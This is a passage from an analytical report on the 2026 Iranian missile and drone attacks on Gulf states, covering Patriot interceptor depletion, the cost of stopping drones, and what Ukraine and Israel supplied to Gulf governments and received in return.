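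Estimates for Saudi Arabia vary most because Riyadh published no running total. Long War Journal counts 680 missiles and drones, while Anadolu counts 1,020. The Emirates took the most in every count. Jalal's *83% of Iran-Linked Attacks Struck Arab States* finds that Iran and its allies fired about twice as many weapons at the Emirates as at Israel.

### Where the Patriot figures come from

The claim that the defenders fired 800 Patriots in three days recurs in accounts of how quickly they used up their missiles. President Zelenskyy announced the figure at a briefing on 5 March and said it was more than Ukraine had received since 2022, according to Kyiv Independent's *More Patriot missiles used in Middle East in 3 days*. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, repeated it the next day as evidence that the West makes too few missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *800 US interceptors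 spent in three Middle East days*.

Kyiv had a reason to present a striking number, since Zelenskyy used the same briefing to offer interceptor drones in exchange for missiles. The Economist's *$6m fireworks* (2026) found that Ukraine's figure covered only certain advanced Patriots and was apparently an estimate, not information from the Gulf states. The magazine's own calculation still made the figure plausible, and early government reports support that conclusion. The Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait reported stopping about 520 missiles in the first days, which would take more than 1,000 interceptor missiles of all types at the usual two shots each.

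The Moshe Dayan Center claims that the Gulf states used 80 percent of their PAC-3 missiles, the most advanced Patriot type, in five weeks. It cites Roberts, but his article does not contain this figure. Roberts writes that the defenders used over 1,000 Patriot missiles in ten days, roughly half of a regional stock of 1,800 to 2,300.

Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (30 March 2026) reports that Iran's attacks had consumed at least 2,400 interceptor missiles. Diakonov (2026), in *Iranian attacks have nearly depleted air defence missile stocks in Gulf states*, cites Bloomberg's estimate that the Gulf states had fewer than 2,800 Patriots of two types before the war. If every interceptor used was a Patriot from those stocks, the attacks had used up at least 86 percent of them. But Bloomberg also reports that Iran fired almost 1,200 ballistic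 missiles, and 2,400 is two interceptors for each. The figure may therefore have been calculated from a doctrine of firing two interceptors per missile rather than from a count of launches.

The size of the original stock is just as uncertain. *$6m fireworks* cites Fabian Hoffmann, a missile researcher at the University of Oslo, who used American export approvals to estimate the most that each country could have bought. His maximum for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates alone is 3,700, which would lower the share used from 86 percent to 65 percent. If Roberts's estimate of 1,800 to 2,300 were correct, the stock would have run out completely. JINSA, a Washington research organisation, estimated that the Emirates and Kuwait had used about 75 percent of their stocks, Bahrain 87 percent and Qatar 40 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post. JINSA's *Interceptors Save Lives, But Stockpiles Are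 Dwindling* explains that these estimates are based on prewar stocks and potential use. The safest conclusion is that several Gulf states used well over half of their Patriots in the first five weeks, while 80 percent for the whole region is possible but unproven.

Factories replace these missiles slowly. At Lockheed's 2025 rate of about 600 PAC-3s a year, 800 missiles take 16 months to make and 2,400 take four years. Lockheed and RTX, which makes the other Patriot missiles, together produced fewer than 1,000 a year, according to Michigan Public's *The soaring demand for Patriot missiles, from the Middle East to Ukraine* (2026). Factories make just 96 missiles a year for THAAD, a larger American system used against ballistic missiles.

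The Gulf states are also waiting behind the United States, which has to refill its own stocks. The think tank CSIS estimated in July that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot missiles left, down from more than 2,300 before the war, and 234 to 278 THAAD missiles, down from 452, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Pentagon has not confirmed these numbers, but an American official told NPR that they appeared accurate. In *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, CSIS expects both stocks to take three years or more to recover.

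### What it costs to stop one drone

Estimates of a Shahed drone's price range from $20,000 to $70,000, the figure the Moshe Dayan Center uses. A defender that fires two $3 million Patriot missiles at one Shahed spends 300 times the drone's price at the low estimate and about 86 times at the high estimate. Roberts's cost-exchange ratio of 100 to 230 assumes a $35,000 drone and a $4 million missile.

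Interceptor drones cost far less per shot, but they miss more often, and their crews and radars cost money even on quiet nights. If each interceptor drone costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the crews and radars at a site cost F a month while the site stops N drones a month, then

cost per drone stopped = c/p + F/N

Suppose a Gulf buyer pays $4,000 for each interceptor drone, the top of Roberts's price range for the Sting, and an invented figure of $1 million a month for the crews and radars at one site. The success rates of 24 and 60 percent are the low and middle estimates from Ukraine. The last row is for the American Merops, which costs about $15,000 and hit up to 95 percent of its targets in tests.

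| Defence | Drones stopped per month | Cost per drone stopped | Ratio for a $20,000 drone | Ratio for a $70,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots, without crews or radar | Any number | $6,000,000 | 300 | 86 |
| $4,000 interceptor drones, 60% success | 100 | $16,700 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $4,000 interceptor drones, 24% success | 100 | $26,700 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| $4,000 interceptor drones, 24% success | 10 | $116,700 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
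| $4,000 interceptor drones, 24% success | 1 | $1,016,700 | 51 | 15 |
| $15,000 interceptor drones, 95% success | 100 | $25,800 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

The number of attacks affects the cost of each drone stopped more than the success rate does. A fall in the success rate from 60 to 24 percent adds $10,000 to that cost, while a fall in attacks from 100 a month to ten adds $90,000. The claim that interceptor drones cost less than the drones they destroy is therefore true for a site that is attacked often, but not for one that goes months without a raid. Interceptor drones are still cheaper than two Patriots if the site stops at least about one drone every six months.

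The formula also applies only if crews can keep trying until they succeed. If they have time for only one volley, and each interceptor drone has a 24 percent chance of success, they have to launch 11 at once for a 95 percent chance of a hit. That costs $44,000, still less than a hundredth of the price of two Patriots.

Gulf states have other cheap options besides Ukrainian interceptor drones. Roberts describes the Emirates' use of helicopters against Shaheds, which takes only a few hundred dollars of ammunition per drone, plus the cost of flying. Modern anti-aircraft guns cost about €4,000 per engagement, but few are for sale. Cables or steel mesh above the most vulnerable parts of a plant can break a drone's propeller or set off its warhead early. These alternatives improve a Gulf buyer's outside option when it bargains with Kyiv, though most of them also need practiced crews and a good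 warning network.

### The value of the target and the size of the stock

Critics of the cost-exchange ratio argue that the price of a defender's missile should be compared with the value of the refinery or city it protects, not with the price of the attacker's drone. *$6m fireworks* makes this argument about ballistic missiles, and Roberts accepts that high-value targets can justify the expense.

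The objection is right when a drone would do enough damage, as an invented example shows. Suppose a drone would do $500 million of damage to a gas plant. Eleven interceptor drones cost $44,000 and leave a 5 percent chance of a hit, for an expected loss of $25 million. Suppose two Patriots cost $6 million and leave a 1 percent chance, for an expected loss of $5 million. Counting both the interceptors and the expected damage, the Patriots total $11 million and the interceptor drones about $25 million, so the Patriots are the better choice despite their very poor cost-exchange ratio. At these success rates, they are worth firing if the drone would do more than about $150 million of damage.

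But the defender can often do better by launching the interceptor drones first and firing the Patriots only if the drones fail. The expected total then falls to about $600,000. This requires detecting the attack early enough to leave time for a second attempt.

The limited supply of interceptors is a stronger reason than their cost to use cheap defences first. A battery with 100 Patriot interceptors can engage 50 ballistic missiles at two shots each. If it has already fired two at each of 20 drones, it can engage only 30. More money will not replace those 40 interceptors in time if the factory needs years to build them.

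Events in 2026 mostly support the view that interceptor missiles ran short before money did. *$6m fireworks* put their cost at $5.1 billion or more by mid-March, which rich oil exporters could afford. Semafor's *Gulf states are rearming rapidly as Iran war reignites* (2026) reports at least 20 major arms purchases and deployments in the Gulf between March and July, but the makers could not deliver missiles that fast. The United States moved some missiles from South Korea. Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026) recounts a late-July New York Times report that Trump had shelved plans to escalate against Iran partly because stocks were low.

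Gulf officials insisted in early March that their weapons systems were well stocked, according to Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026). But the war was only in its fourth day, and no government under attack would want to admit a shortage. Kuwait and Bahrain were still reporting interceptions in November, so it would be too strong to say that the Gulf states ran out of interceptors.

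It is less clear that drones caused the shortage. Roberts calls Shaheds central to it and cites Ukrainian advisers who said that Gulf crews at first "thoughtlessly" fired several of their best missiles at single drones. Hoffmann, however, suggests that missile-defence systems stopped only 5 to 10 percent of the drones, while aircraft and cheaper weapons dealt with the rest. By mid-March the Gulf states had reported stopping 887 missiles and 2,581 drones. If they fired two interceptor missiles at each missile and one for every 20 drones, they used about 1,900, including about 130 (7 percent) on drones. Even if they had fired one for every four drones, that share would be 27 percent.

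Most of the Patriots were therefore probably fired at ballistic missiles. On these assumptions, better defences against drones would have saved between 130 and 650 interceptor missiles in the first two weeks. The upper figure is about a year's production of PAC-3s, so the saving could have been valuable, but it would not have ended the shortage.

### What cheap defences cannot stop

No interceptor drone can stop a ballistic missile. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile needs a speed of at least √(gR) to travel a distance R, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 500 kilometres that is about 2.2 kilometres a second, or 8,000 km/h, and the missile comes down nearly as fast until the air slows it. At 2 kilometres a second it covers 30 kilometres, the range of a typical interceptor drone, in 15 seconds. A drone flying at 300 km/h would travel just over a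 kilometre in that time.

Jamming does little against ballistic missiles, which can coast to their targets without satellite navigation. Guns and steel mesh may protect against small drones but offer little protection from a large warhead arriving at several times the speed of sound. Park writes in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that Patriot and THAAD have "no good alternatives" against ballistic missiles, since American ships with suitable missiles are usually too far away. Cruise missiles are slower, but at around 800 km/h they are still too fast for most interceptor drones.

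Cheap defences can still help indirectly, by protecting the radars that missile batteries depend on. Iranian drones and missiles struck early-warning radars in Qatar, Jordan and the Emirates. Roberts reports that as radar coverage thinned, crews had less precise warning and fired more interceptor missiles at each threat. A few guns or interceptor drones around a billion-dollar radar might therefore save many Patriot missiles.

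Ukraine has the same weakness despite its skill against drones. On 1 August 2026 Russia fired 27 ballistic missiles at the country, and Ukraine stopped one. Zelenskyy said Ukraine had no missiles left for its Patriots. Kyiv therefore most needed Patriot missiles from the Gulf states, which were also short of them.

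## What Ukraine and Israel supplied to the Gulf states and what they received, 2026

On 3 March, the fourth day of Iran's attacks, journalists asked President Zelenskyy whether Middle Eastern states had requested Ukraine's help. He replied that Ukraine could not give up weapons it was short of, but would exchange some of its interceptor drones for PAC-3 missiles (Romanenko, *Ukraine willing to swap interceptor drones for Patriot missiles, Zelenskyy says*, 2026). Two days later he told a briefing that he would like to receive the missiles "quietly", according to RBC-Ukraine.

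Israel did not publicly ask for anything in return for its help. Early in the war, Prime Minister Netanyahu spoke by phone to the Emirati president, Mohammed bin Zayed, and then ordered an Iron Dome battery and several dozen soldiers to the Emirates, according to Axios. Israel had sold arms to the Emirates for years and had an embassy there. Ukraine had almost no defence ties with the Gulf states, and it wanted some of their scarcest weapons.

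### The specialists Kyiv sent

Ukraine sent military instructors to the Middle East before it sold anything there. They had been in the region for about three weeks when Zelenskyy toured it from 26 to 29 March, according to *Zelensky visits the Middle East* (Sienicki, 2026), an analysis for the Polish research institute OSW. Zelenskyy said 228 specialists were in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait and Jordan. He told journalists that local crews dealt with the ballistic missiles while the Ukrainians concentrated on the Shahed drones, The Jerusalem Post reported. On 26 March he also named Bahrain and said Ukraine was helping to defend American bases.

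Some of the Ukrainians took part in the fighting. Rustem Umerov, then head of Ukraine's security council, said that Kyiv had deployed interceptor units to protect civilian and critical infrastructure, according to PBS's *Zelenskyy says Ukraine is using drone expertise to help 5 countries against*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zelensky says Ukrainian forces shot down Shahed drones in Middle Eastern countries* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces destroyed Shaheds in several countries before the April ceasefire. "This was not about a training mission or exercises," said Zelenskyy, who did not name the countries. Without a count of launches and hits, outsiders cannot judge whether the crews did as well as they do at home.

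An even split of the 228 people would put about 46 in each country. That is enough to advise commanders and guard a few sites around the clock, but not to cover a country's refineries, ports, airports and desalination plants. Ukraine would have had difficulty sending many more. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine barters with Gulf states* points out that experienced drone operators were already needed at the front, and that few of them both spoke good English and knew how to teach. A source in the armed forces told the outlet that commanders also feared people sent abroad might desert or reveal secrets. They were therefore reluctant to send their best people and planned to supervise every foreign mission closely.

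### Offering drones under an export ban

Ukraine did not let its companies sell interceptor drones in the Gulf while its soldiers were using them there. Adamowski (2026) writes in *Ukraine could lift arms-exports ban this year as would-be buyers line up* that the law required arms makers to deliver their entire output to Ukraine's own forces. OSW's *Exports under special supervision* (2026) describes an informal ban by the country's leaders instead. By early March, the state export service had suspended weapons exports to the region and stopped reviewing applications, although about a dozen older permits for services, technology and spare parts remained valid. An industry source told Euromaidan Press that the only legal way for a Ukrainian drone to reach the Gulf was in the military experts' luggage.

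Oleksii Melnyk of the Razumkov Centre, a Kyiv think tank, considered the ban a negotiating tactic. In razomua.media's *Kyiv blocks direct drone sales to the Middle East*, he argues that the state wanted package deals that would trade interceptor drones for PAC-3 missiles, aircraft and money for the defence industry. Zelenskyy supported this reading when he said during the March tour, "Simple sales do not interest us," according to Yurchuk (2026), in *Ukraine looks to leverage its help to Arab Gulf states*. Sienicki also reports that officials attributed the lack of export decisions to the need to settle political terms first.

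A government that controls all sales can hold out for something only another government can give, such as Patriot missiles. Private companies have no use for Patriots, so they would sell for cash, and competition among dozens of them would push the price down towards their costs. But holding out makes the buyer wait, and a buyer under attack may prefer to order from someone else.

Waiting also hurt Ukraine. OSW reports that its arms industry could produce about $50 billion worth of goods in 2026, while the state planned to buy no more than $13 billion. In October 2025, 51 percent of drone makers were considering moving production abroad, and 61 percent gave export restrictions as a reason. Each company that leaves weakens the government's control over supply. Zelenskyy publicly criticised firms that had begun making interceptor drones abroad "behind the state's back" and warned that they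 could lose state contracts.

Tactics were only part of the reason for the delay. Ukraine also needed weapons for its own war, and Euromaidan Press describes an export system in which any of half a dozen agencies could stop a deal. In January the government had created Defence City, a legal scheme that promised member companies a decision in 15 days instead of 90. A defence ministry source said this was not enough to get exports moving.

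### Three ten-year agreements

Zelenskyy's March tour produced ten-year agreements with Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The agreement with the Emirates took longer, but on 19 April he announced that all three states had signed, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Signs 10-Year Defense Export Deals With 3 Middle East Countries*. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March he had called the agreements "10-year strategic-level contracts" worth "billions" but declined to give a figure.

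The Moshe Dayan Center describes the documents as memoranda of understanding that oblige neither side to spend anything, so calling them "contracts" was misleading. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Signs Historic “Drone Deal” With Saudi Arabia, Qatar, and UAE* says that later contracts with the Ukrainian government and private companies will put them into effect. Kyiv Post reported Zelenskyy as saying that the wider Drone Deal framework would include at least ten separate contracts. In a statement quoted by DW, Qatar's defence ministry described its agreement modestly, as covering technology, joint investments and "the exchange of expertise in countering missiles and unmanned aerial systems". Zelenskyy said it also provided for factories run jointly with Qatar.

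Ukrainian officials differ on which agreements count as Drone Deals. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Drone Deal* presents those with the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar as the first. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The Government streamlines technology and weapons transfers under the Drone Deal* lists only the Netherlands, Lithuania and Latvia as having concluded one by the end of June. According to the website of the President of Ukraine (2026), there were nine by 7 July, including three signed that day. The other six would be the defence ministry's three and the three Gulf agreements, so the ministry may have left out the latter because they were looser documents.

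The table separates signed agreements from the help and equipment that Ukraine supplied.

| State | Agreement with Ukraine | Specialists in March | Drone contracts or deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Ten years, signed in March | Yes | One reported purchase by a Saudi arms company |
| United Arab Emirates | Ten years, announced in April | Yes | First deliveries reported in April |
| Qatar | Ten years, signed in March | Yes | None announced |
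| Kuwait | In talks | Yes | None announced |
| Bahrain | In talks | Yes, according to Zelenskyy | None announced |
| Oman | In talks | None reported | None announced |
| Jordan | In talks | Yes | None announced |

Progress after the signings was slow. On 24 April Zelenskyy and the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, discussed air defence expertise, energy and food security, and told their officials to carry out the agreement promptly, according to the website of the President of Ukraine (2026). UNN's *Зеленский и принц Саудовской Аравии обсудили сотрудничество в сфере дронов* (2026) reports that they discussed the Drone Deal again on 10 August. Two weeks later Ukraine's ambassador to Kuwait was still announcing that his country was ready to supply drones, according to Arab Times' *Ukraine offers Kuwait drones, strategic defense partnership* (2026), although Ukrainian specialists had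 been working in Kuwait five months earlier.

### Missiles, aircraft, diesel and money

Kyiv wanted PAC-3 missiles most, and no public evidence shows that any came from the Gulf. After his tour, Zelenskyy said that some Middle Eastern partners had agreed to supply them, according to Ukrinform's *New Patriot missiles delivered to Ukraine, Zelensky confirms*. But when a batch of Patriot missiles arrived in early April, he thanked only unnamed "partners". Another batch came in August, but *Zelenskiy says Ukraine has received “some” Patriot missiles but nowhere near enough* (Aris, 2026) links it to meetings of Ukraine's European supporters.

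A Gulf government may have sent missiles secretly, as Zelenskyy had suggested, but any deliveries before 1 August must have been small or quickly used up, because he said that day that Ukraine had none left for its Patriots. A better clue is his statement to reporters on 15 July, covered in KP.UA's *Зеленський розповів про таємну угоду з Близьким Сходом щодо балістики*, that Ukraine had an undisclosed arrangement with the Middle East for missiles that stop ballistic missiles. The arrangement depended on the war there ending completely, and Iran and the United States were still fighting in December, so the condition had not been met.

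The difference in price made the exchange hard to arrange. A Patriot missile costs $4 million and an interceptor drone $4,000, so one missile is worth 1,000 drones. A hundred missiles, which Ukraine could use up in a few nights of heavy attacks, would be worth 100,000 drones, as many as it made in all of 2025. Kyiv could also offer training, software and radars, but the missiles are worth more than their list price to a state that still expects to be attacked and would wait years for replacements. Any transfer would also need American consent.

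In Qatar, Zelenskyy also asked for a squadron of Mirage 2000-5 fighters, according to the Moshe Dayan Center. Neither government has announced a transfer.

Diesel looked more achievable. On 28 March Zelenskyy said he had secured at least a year's supply and left the details to the state energy company Naftogaz, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Zelenskyy Secures a Year’s Supply of Diesel for Ukraine*. Sienicki identifies Saudi Arabia as the supplier but cautions that the agreement was only political and set no price or volume. S&P Global reports that Saudi tankers delivered fuel in July to Romania, the main hub for shipments to Ukraine. Some of it may have reached Ukrainian pumps, but the sale may have been unrelated to drones, since Saudi Arabia also sells diesel to customers that have none to offer. Without a price, it is unclear whether Ukraine received a favour or just another supplier.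 Even at the full market price, guaranteed deliveries would have helped while Iran was blocking the Strait of Hormuz.

Zelenskyy made his strongest claim in the remarks published on 10 April, when he said Ukraine was already receiving oil, diesel, weapons to protect its energy system and "in some cases" money in exchange for its help, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. He gave no amounts and named no countries. The claim may be true, since Gulf governments could easily have paid for the specialists' work, but it cannot be checked against a contract or a shipment.

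### The July reform and the permits that followed

Ukraine opened a faster route for arms exports only on 8 July, when the rules described in Baker McKenzie's *Ukraine introduces a controlled arms export framework* (2026) took effect. The state export service must decide on an application within 30 days, and if the defence ministry or an intelligence agency does not reply in time, it is treated as having consented. Applications on this route do not need to go to an interagency commission, which still handles sensitive goods and any case to which an intelligence agency objects.

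The route is open only to countries that have a Drone Deal or a similar agreement with Ukraine. A memorandum is enough, so the agreements with Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates could qualify, but the foreign ministry decides every quarter which countries are on the list. Contracts for anything other than parts must also be worth more than about $340,000, the price of about 85 interceptor drones at $4,000 each. A buyer who wants a few dozen to test must therefore use the slower procedure.

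A state that imports Ukrainian technology has to accept strict end-use control. It may use the technology but does not own it, may make only the agreed quantities, and may not pass anything on without Ukraine's written consent. It also has to tell Ukraine about every improvement it makes, which matters because the field changes every few months. If a Gulf factory sells its products to a third country, the Ukrainian budget receives 20 percent of their value, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine.

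Exporters also pay a fee of 20 or 30 percent, depending on the goods. If the state charges it on the sale price, a $4,000 interceptor drone would cost at most $5,200, still about a third of the price of the American Merops. The fee alone would not drive Gulf buyers away. Delay was the greater danger, and in March Dmytro Sledyuk, a drone instructor in Kyiv, warned that foreign interest would fade if the process took more than a year.

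By early October the fast route had produced no permits, according to LB.ua's *Що з Drone Deal і коли запрацює фасттрек* (2026), an interview with Davyd Aloian, who heads the interagency commission. The commission had stopped work for more than a month in the summer, after Zelenskyy replaced the secretary of the security council and the new secretary brought in new staff. This interruption is hard to explain as bargaining, because by then Kyiv had signed its agreements, written its conditions and promised its companies faster decisions.

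The slower route did produce approvals in the autumn. On 10 October, Ukrinform's *РНБО* (2026) reported that 18 companies had permission to sell weapons abroad. On 19 November, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine announced in *понад 550 заявок на експорт озброєння розглянула Міжвідомча комісія* that the commission had considered more than 550 applications and approved 92 percent. Those totals cover every destination, and a permit does not prove that a sale took place.

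### Too few operators, and a blocked investment

On 28 April Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reported that the Emirates had obtained exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptor drones from SkyFall, the maker of the P1-Sun, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The Emirates had the money and political will to get the drones within two months of the first attack, but the first deliveries reportedly ran into a critical shortage of operators and incomplete integration. Manufacturers in Ukraine had also found crews and radar links harder to provide than drones.

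If the report is right, the Emirates used their bargaining power as a buyer to obtain exclusivity. The contract would deny two neighbours one product and give the Emirates an advantage that money alone would not guarantee. Saudi Arabia could still buy similar drones from other Ukrainian companies. TAF Industries, for example, offers its version of the Octopus for export, according to the Moshe Dayan Center. The exclusive contract would also reduce competition among Kyiv's customers, whereas a supplier normally wants buyers to compete.

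Another Emirati plan stalled in Ukraine. EDGE, a state-owned Emirati arms group, had agreed to pay $760 million for 30 percent of Fire Point, a Ukrainian maker of long-range attack drones and missiles, which would value the whole company at about $2.5 billion. In mid-March Ukraine's competition authority had not approved the purchase, according to a report cited by the Moshe Dayan Center. EDGE had probably approached Fire Point before Iran attacked, since an offer made after 28 February is unlikely to have reached the regulator by then. The offer shows that the Emirates wanted a share of Ukraine's arms industry, but it is poor evidence of what they would pay for counter-drone skills.

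### Who got the orders

By 16 September, Gulf governments had announced or approved defence contracts worth more than $5 billion since the war began, according to a Bloomberg count cited in *Мільярди на захист від дронів* (Шподарева, 2026). The companies competing for the orders included Anduril and RTX from the United States, Rheinmetall from Germany and EOS from Australia. The Trump administration had approved a possible $2 billion sale of Anduril's counter-drone systems to Kuwait. If Bloomberg counted the full amount, this sale makes up nearly two fifths of the total. The article does not break down the rest by company.

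Ukrainian manufacturers reported interest from the region, but nobody had publicly announced a commercial deal with them. However, the trade site C-UAS Hub relayed a report that a Saudi arms company had signed for Ukrainian interceptor drones, and deliveries to the Emirates imply some arrangement with SkyFall. Public announcements may miss part of the trade, and their dollar values give more weight to expensive products. An order for 10,000 interceptor drones at $4,000 each would total $40 million, less than 1 percent of Bloomberg's total, but would be enough for thousands of attempted interceptions.

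Even so, the large orders show that Gulf buyers had alternatives and used them. Kuwait is the clearest case. It had Ukrainian specialists in March, but by September Anduril had Washington's approval for a sale there. On 12 November Militarnyi's *Unknown Middle Eastern Country Orders LOCUST Laser Systems to Counter Drones* (2026) reported a $405 million order for American anti-drone lasers from AeroVironment. The customer is unnamed and may not be a Gulf state. If it is, this is another sale Kyiv did not get. None of these systems has Ukraine's record against large Shahed raids, but their makers could take an order as soon as Washington approved it and did not ask for missiles in return.

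### What Israel sent to the Emirates

Israel's help was quicker and simpler to arrange. Israel sent the Emirates an Iron Dome battery, which a senior Israeli official told Axios was the first it had ever sent to another country. A second official said the battery shot down dozens of Iranian missiles. Even 99 would be less than a fifth of the roughly 550 missiles that Iran fired at the Emirates, and the Emirati forces had Patriot and THAAD batteries of their own. Israel may have sent more than one battery, since NPR's *U.S. ambassador to Israel says Israel sent Iron Dome batteries* (2026) reports that the ambassador, Mike Huckabee, later spoke of "batteries".

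Israel also reportedly sent the Emirates a version of its Iron Beam laser, along with Spectro, a surveillance system that helps crews find approaching drones. How well either worked there is not publicly known. The Israeli air force also bombed short-range missiles in southern Iran before Iran could launch them at the Gulf states, a service Ukraine could not have offered.

Israeli soldiers operated the Iron Dome battery, so Israel kept control of its software and could take everything home when the war ended. Ukraine wanted to train local crews and build factories. That would give the buyer a more lasting capability, but Kyiv could not take the skills back if relations worsened.

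The deployment carried risks for both governments. Netanyahu gave away part of Israel's air defences while Iran was firing at Israel, which could have angered Israelis. The Emirates accepted Israeli soldiers on their soil at a time when many Arabs were furious about the destruction of Gaza. Emirati officials told Axios that the war had changed public opinion, and that people would look kindly on anyone who helped defend the country.

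In return, Israel received gratitude and closer military cooperation. "We are not going to forget it," a senior Emirati official said. Both governments said their partnership was closer than ever. But no sale, payment or diplomatic concession has been publicly tied to the battery. Israel also had a reason of its own to help, because every Iranian missile or launcher destroyed near the Emirates weakened a common enemy.

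Huckabee hoped for a larger reward, the expansion of the Abraham Accords. He presented the deployment as a benefit of the accords and said he was very optimistic that more countries would soon join. He argued that Gulf states had to decide whether Iran or Israel was more likely to attack them.

Saudi Arabia did not follow the Emirates in recognising Israel. It still wants progress towards a Palestinian state first, and Israel's campaigns in Gaza, Lebanon and Syria have made recognition harder to justify to the Saudi public. The war also gave Riyadh a reason to doubt Huckabee's argument, because the Emirates had recognised Israel and still took more Iranian fire than any other Gulf state. Proximity to Iran and American bases may explain that better than recognition does, but the Emirati example hardly shows that recognition brings safety. Saudi Arabia could also get help against drones from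 Ukraine, which wanted missiles, fuel and investment in return. Those are easier for the kingdom to give than recognition of Israel.

Israel also had less to offer against cheap drones than its reputation suggested. Hezbollah and the Houthis had repeatedly got drones through its defences, and an Iron Dome missile costs about as much as a Shahed. Israel refused to supply Ukraine with Iron Dome in 2022, but the Moshe Dayan Center, an Israeli institute, cites media reports that Israel has since asked Ukraine about building defences against large combined attacks. Neither government has announced an agreement on this.

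### What the Gulf governments wanted

The Gulf governments bought from Ukraine partly to depend less on the United States. The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership* lists their complaints about buying American weapons: overstretched factories, rising prices, frequent policy changes and restrictions on how buyers could use the weapons. The Moshe Dayan Center adds that the US Congress reviews major sales, so a political dispute in Washington can leave a Gulf state without ammunition.

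Ukraine only partly solves these problems. Its factories have spare capacity and its drones are cheap, but it also decides where its technology may go and gives its own army priority. A Gulf state that switched entirely to Ukrainian equipment would exchange one foreign government's restrictions for another's. Using both suppliers makes more sense because it gives each a reason to offer better terms. By September the Gulf states were considering Turkey as well as Ukraine for joint production, according to Шподарева.

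The Gulf states also want different things from Kyiv. The Moshe Dayan Center reports that Saudi Arabia hopes to build its own drones, partly to create skilled jobs under its economic plan, Vision 2030, and eventually to export the drones. The Emirates prefer to buy shares in promising Ukrainian companies. Qatar wants Ukrainian equipment and software for a defence network built with British and American firms, mainly to protect its gas facilities and shipping. Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman want interceptor drones that work with the defences they already have. Ukraine's rules suit the last three states best. Saudi Arabia would need Kyiv's permission for each export and owe it a fifth of the price, and Emirati investors have already met resistance from a Ukrainian regulator.

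Boris Sharov, who wrote the Moshe Dayan Center's analysis, argues that Gulf rulers also signed agreements with Kyiv to warn Moscow that their neutrality had limits and that they could begin to finance Ukraine's defence industry. The Gulf states had stayed neutral after Russia invaded Ukraine, traded with Moscow and cooperated with it on oil production. Russia then gave Iran intelligence and drone technology that Iran used against them.

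The evidence for this is thin. Sharov acknowledges that Gulf officials have not criticised Russia directly and still cooperate with Moscow. So far the agreements have not harmed Moscow. States under attack by Shaheds had an obvious reason to seek help from the country with the most experience against them, whatever Moscow thought. A large Gulf investment in Ukrainian weapons after the Iranian threat had faded would be better evidence of a message to Russia.

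Gulf governments also had bargaining power. They could pay cash for almost any system on the market, and they held some of the few Patriot missiles outside American control, although they needed Washington's permission to pass them on. Their need for outside help became less urgent after April, when Iran's large barrages stopped, while Ukraine's need for Patriots became more urgent. Kyiv's bargaining position was therefore probably strongest in March, when its own rules prevented it from delivering drones in quantity.

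### The three tests applied

The table applies the three questions from the start to both suppliers.

| Test | Ukraine | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| What did it ask for? | PAC-3 missiles, Mirage fighters, diesel, money and joint production | No price in public; its American ally wanted more states to recognise Israel |
| What did it demonstrably receive? | Three ten-year framework agreements; Zelenskyy says also fuel, weapons and money, without amounts | Emirati gratitude and closer military cooperation; no new recognition from a Gulf state |
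| What would probably have happened without the expertise? | Little defence cooperation; perhaps ordinary purchases of diesel | A close partnership with the Emirates anyway, but probably less goodwill |

Zelenskyy had visited Riyadh, Abu Dhabi and Doha before 2026, but according to Sienicki those talks dealt mainly with humanitarian aid, trade, peace negotiations and the return of children whom Russia had abducted. The three governments had shown no interest in defence cooperation. Within five weeks of Iran's first attack, two of them had signed ten-year security agreements with Kyiv. Iran's attacks created the demand for counter-drone expertise, but Ukraine could hardly have met it without its experience against the same drones. That expertise probably earned Ukraine the agreements, and with them access to governments that had avoided close ties, but there is no good evidence that it has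 yet earned Ukraine any Patriot missiles.

Israel's case is harder to judge because the Emirates had recognised it and bought its weapons long before the war. The Emirati officials who praised Israel to Axios also thanked the United States, France, Britain, Italy and Australia, so supplying Iron Dome was not necessary to earn their goodwill. Tareq al-Otaiba, a former official of the Emirates' national security council, singled out Israel and the United States as "true allies", but he credited them with intelligence and diplomatic support as well as military aid. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the goodwill towards Israel is due to its air defences.

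## What Ukraine's expertise changed in its dealings with Washington and Europe

A Gulf state would have needed American consent to give Ukraine its Patriot missiles, so Kyiv's most important negotiations were with Washington. They began well before Iran attacked the Gulf. Ukrainian officials first proposed cooperation on drones to the White House in August 2025, according to UAS Vision's *Ukraine and US Near Landmark Drone Defence Deal*, which reprints a CBS News report from May 2026. President Trump had privately praised Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukrainian pilots used drones hidden in trucks inside Russia to destroy dozens of parked warplanes. His interest seems to have started with Ukraine's skill in attacking with drones rather than in stopping them.

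A Ukrainian delegation held technical talks in the United States around the start of October, according to SOFX's *Ukraine, US Hold Technical Talks on Five-Year Drone Deal* (2025). *Ukraine's Drone Tech Heads to the Pentagon*, by Litnarovych, describes a plan for the Americans to buy Ukrainian drones and produce them jointly with Ukraine. Each side needed something the other had, since Ukraine's factories could make far more weapons than the state could afford to buy, and American factories made few cheap drones. One Ukrainian company planned to make more than 3 million first-person-view drones in 2026, ten times as many as the United States built in 2025.

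The proposal still made little progress. On 12 March 2026, while Shaheds were hitting American bases, Zelenskyy was waiting for the White House to approve it, as Arhirova (2026) reported in *Ukraine awaits U.S. sign-off on drone production deal, Zelenskyy says*.

### Asking for help and refusing it

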